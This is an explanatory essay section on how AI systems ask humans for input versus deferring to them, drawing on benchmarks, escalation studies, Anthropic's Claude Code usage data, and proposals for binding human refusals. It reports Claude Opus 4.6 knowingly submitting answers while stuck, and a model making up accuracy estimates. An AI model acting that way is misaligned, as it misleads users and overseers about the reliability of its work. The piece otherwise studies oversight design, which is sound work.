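In the slow program example, a pessimistic method returns Response A, the small fix, without any human query. This response stays close to what people have already approved, but they get no new say. An optimistic method generates Response C, the unusual algorithm, and a labeler judges it afterwards. People can then decide whether the new behavior continues, but only after it has happened once. Judging afterwards is acceptable for text in a training run, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

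With a human query, a labeler compares B and C before the system settles on either. This gives people more influence than they have under pessimism, and gives it to them earlier than optimism does if the responses are only candidates. The system still decides which response to favor. Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves more to people than any of these methods. When its cautious plan seems worse than what a skilled programmer could do, it lets the programmer write the code. Cohen and Hutter adapted the design from an earlier optimistic agent, replacing the best case with the worst case.

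### Agents that learn when to ask

Recent work on AI agents is closer to the formal models because the agent itself asks questions while doing a task. Early results are mixed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models from early 2026 could request it through a tool, with another language model playing the human. They solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the information at the start, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

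In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for finding more of the gaps. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

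*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies a form of asking that does hand over the decision. A model makes a prediction, then either acts on it or escalates the case to a person. If an error is R times as bad as taking up the person's time, a well-calibrated model should escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 75% for R = 4 and 99% for R = 100.

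The eight models tested had very different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini tended to escalate only when its accuracy was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate whenever its accuracy was below about 91%. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model to calculate the expected cost made its decisions almost perfect when the prompt gave its accuracy. Without that figure, the model made up estimates and chose correctly about 84% of the time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds that a system that escalates to a stronger model instead of a person similarly depends on calibration.

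Much of this work treats people as a source of information. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), which trains a Minecraft agent to consult an expert, describes the expert as an interactive tool. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), several agents share one busy person, and an agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer before the person responds. Coordinating the questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that a robot explored better and needed less work from supervisors when it learned to predict how useful an intervention would be. But asking for help only when it is useful does not amount to accepting anyone's authority.

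Usage data show the same emphasis. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to seek approval or confirmation before acting. Users can also interrupt it whether or not it is uncertain. Experienced users did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they more often let it act without approving each step.

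### Design changes that would bring querying closer to deference

To address misplaced confidence in the reward model, a developer could send a fixed share of comparisons to people throughout training, however certain the model is. Random audits do this, and they give people more control if someone outside the training team chooses some of the questions. Labelers would also need a way to reject both responses or report a problem that the comparison does not cover. None of this helps if the labelers share the reward model's error, unless some of them have more time or better information.

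Making people's answers binding would do more, because the answers would then constrain what the developer or agent can do. A developer could commit in advance not to release a model if auditors find a specified kind of failure. If an agent asks before acting, a separate module like the one Carey proposes could block the action when the person refuses, so that the agent's own estimate could not outweigh the refusal.

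Requiring approval for every action would make an agent much less useful, but requiring it only for irreversible actions might have little effect on its usefulness. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. Claude classified these from individual actions, so the true share could differ. The rule would also depend on recognizing irreversible actions beforehand.

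If people's answers are binding, the AI system also has to act on their mistakes, including mistakes it would not have made itself. A developer can limit this harm by making refusals binding but not approvals. A mistaken refusal then usually means losing the value of one action, while an action that people wrongly approve still has to pass the system's other checks.
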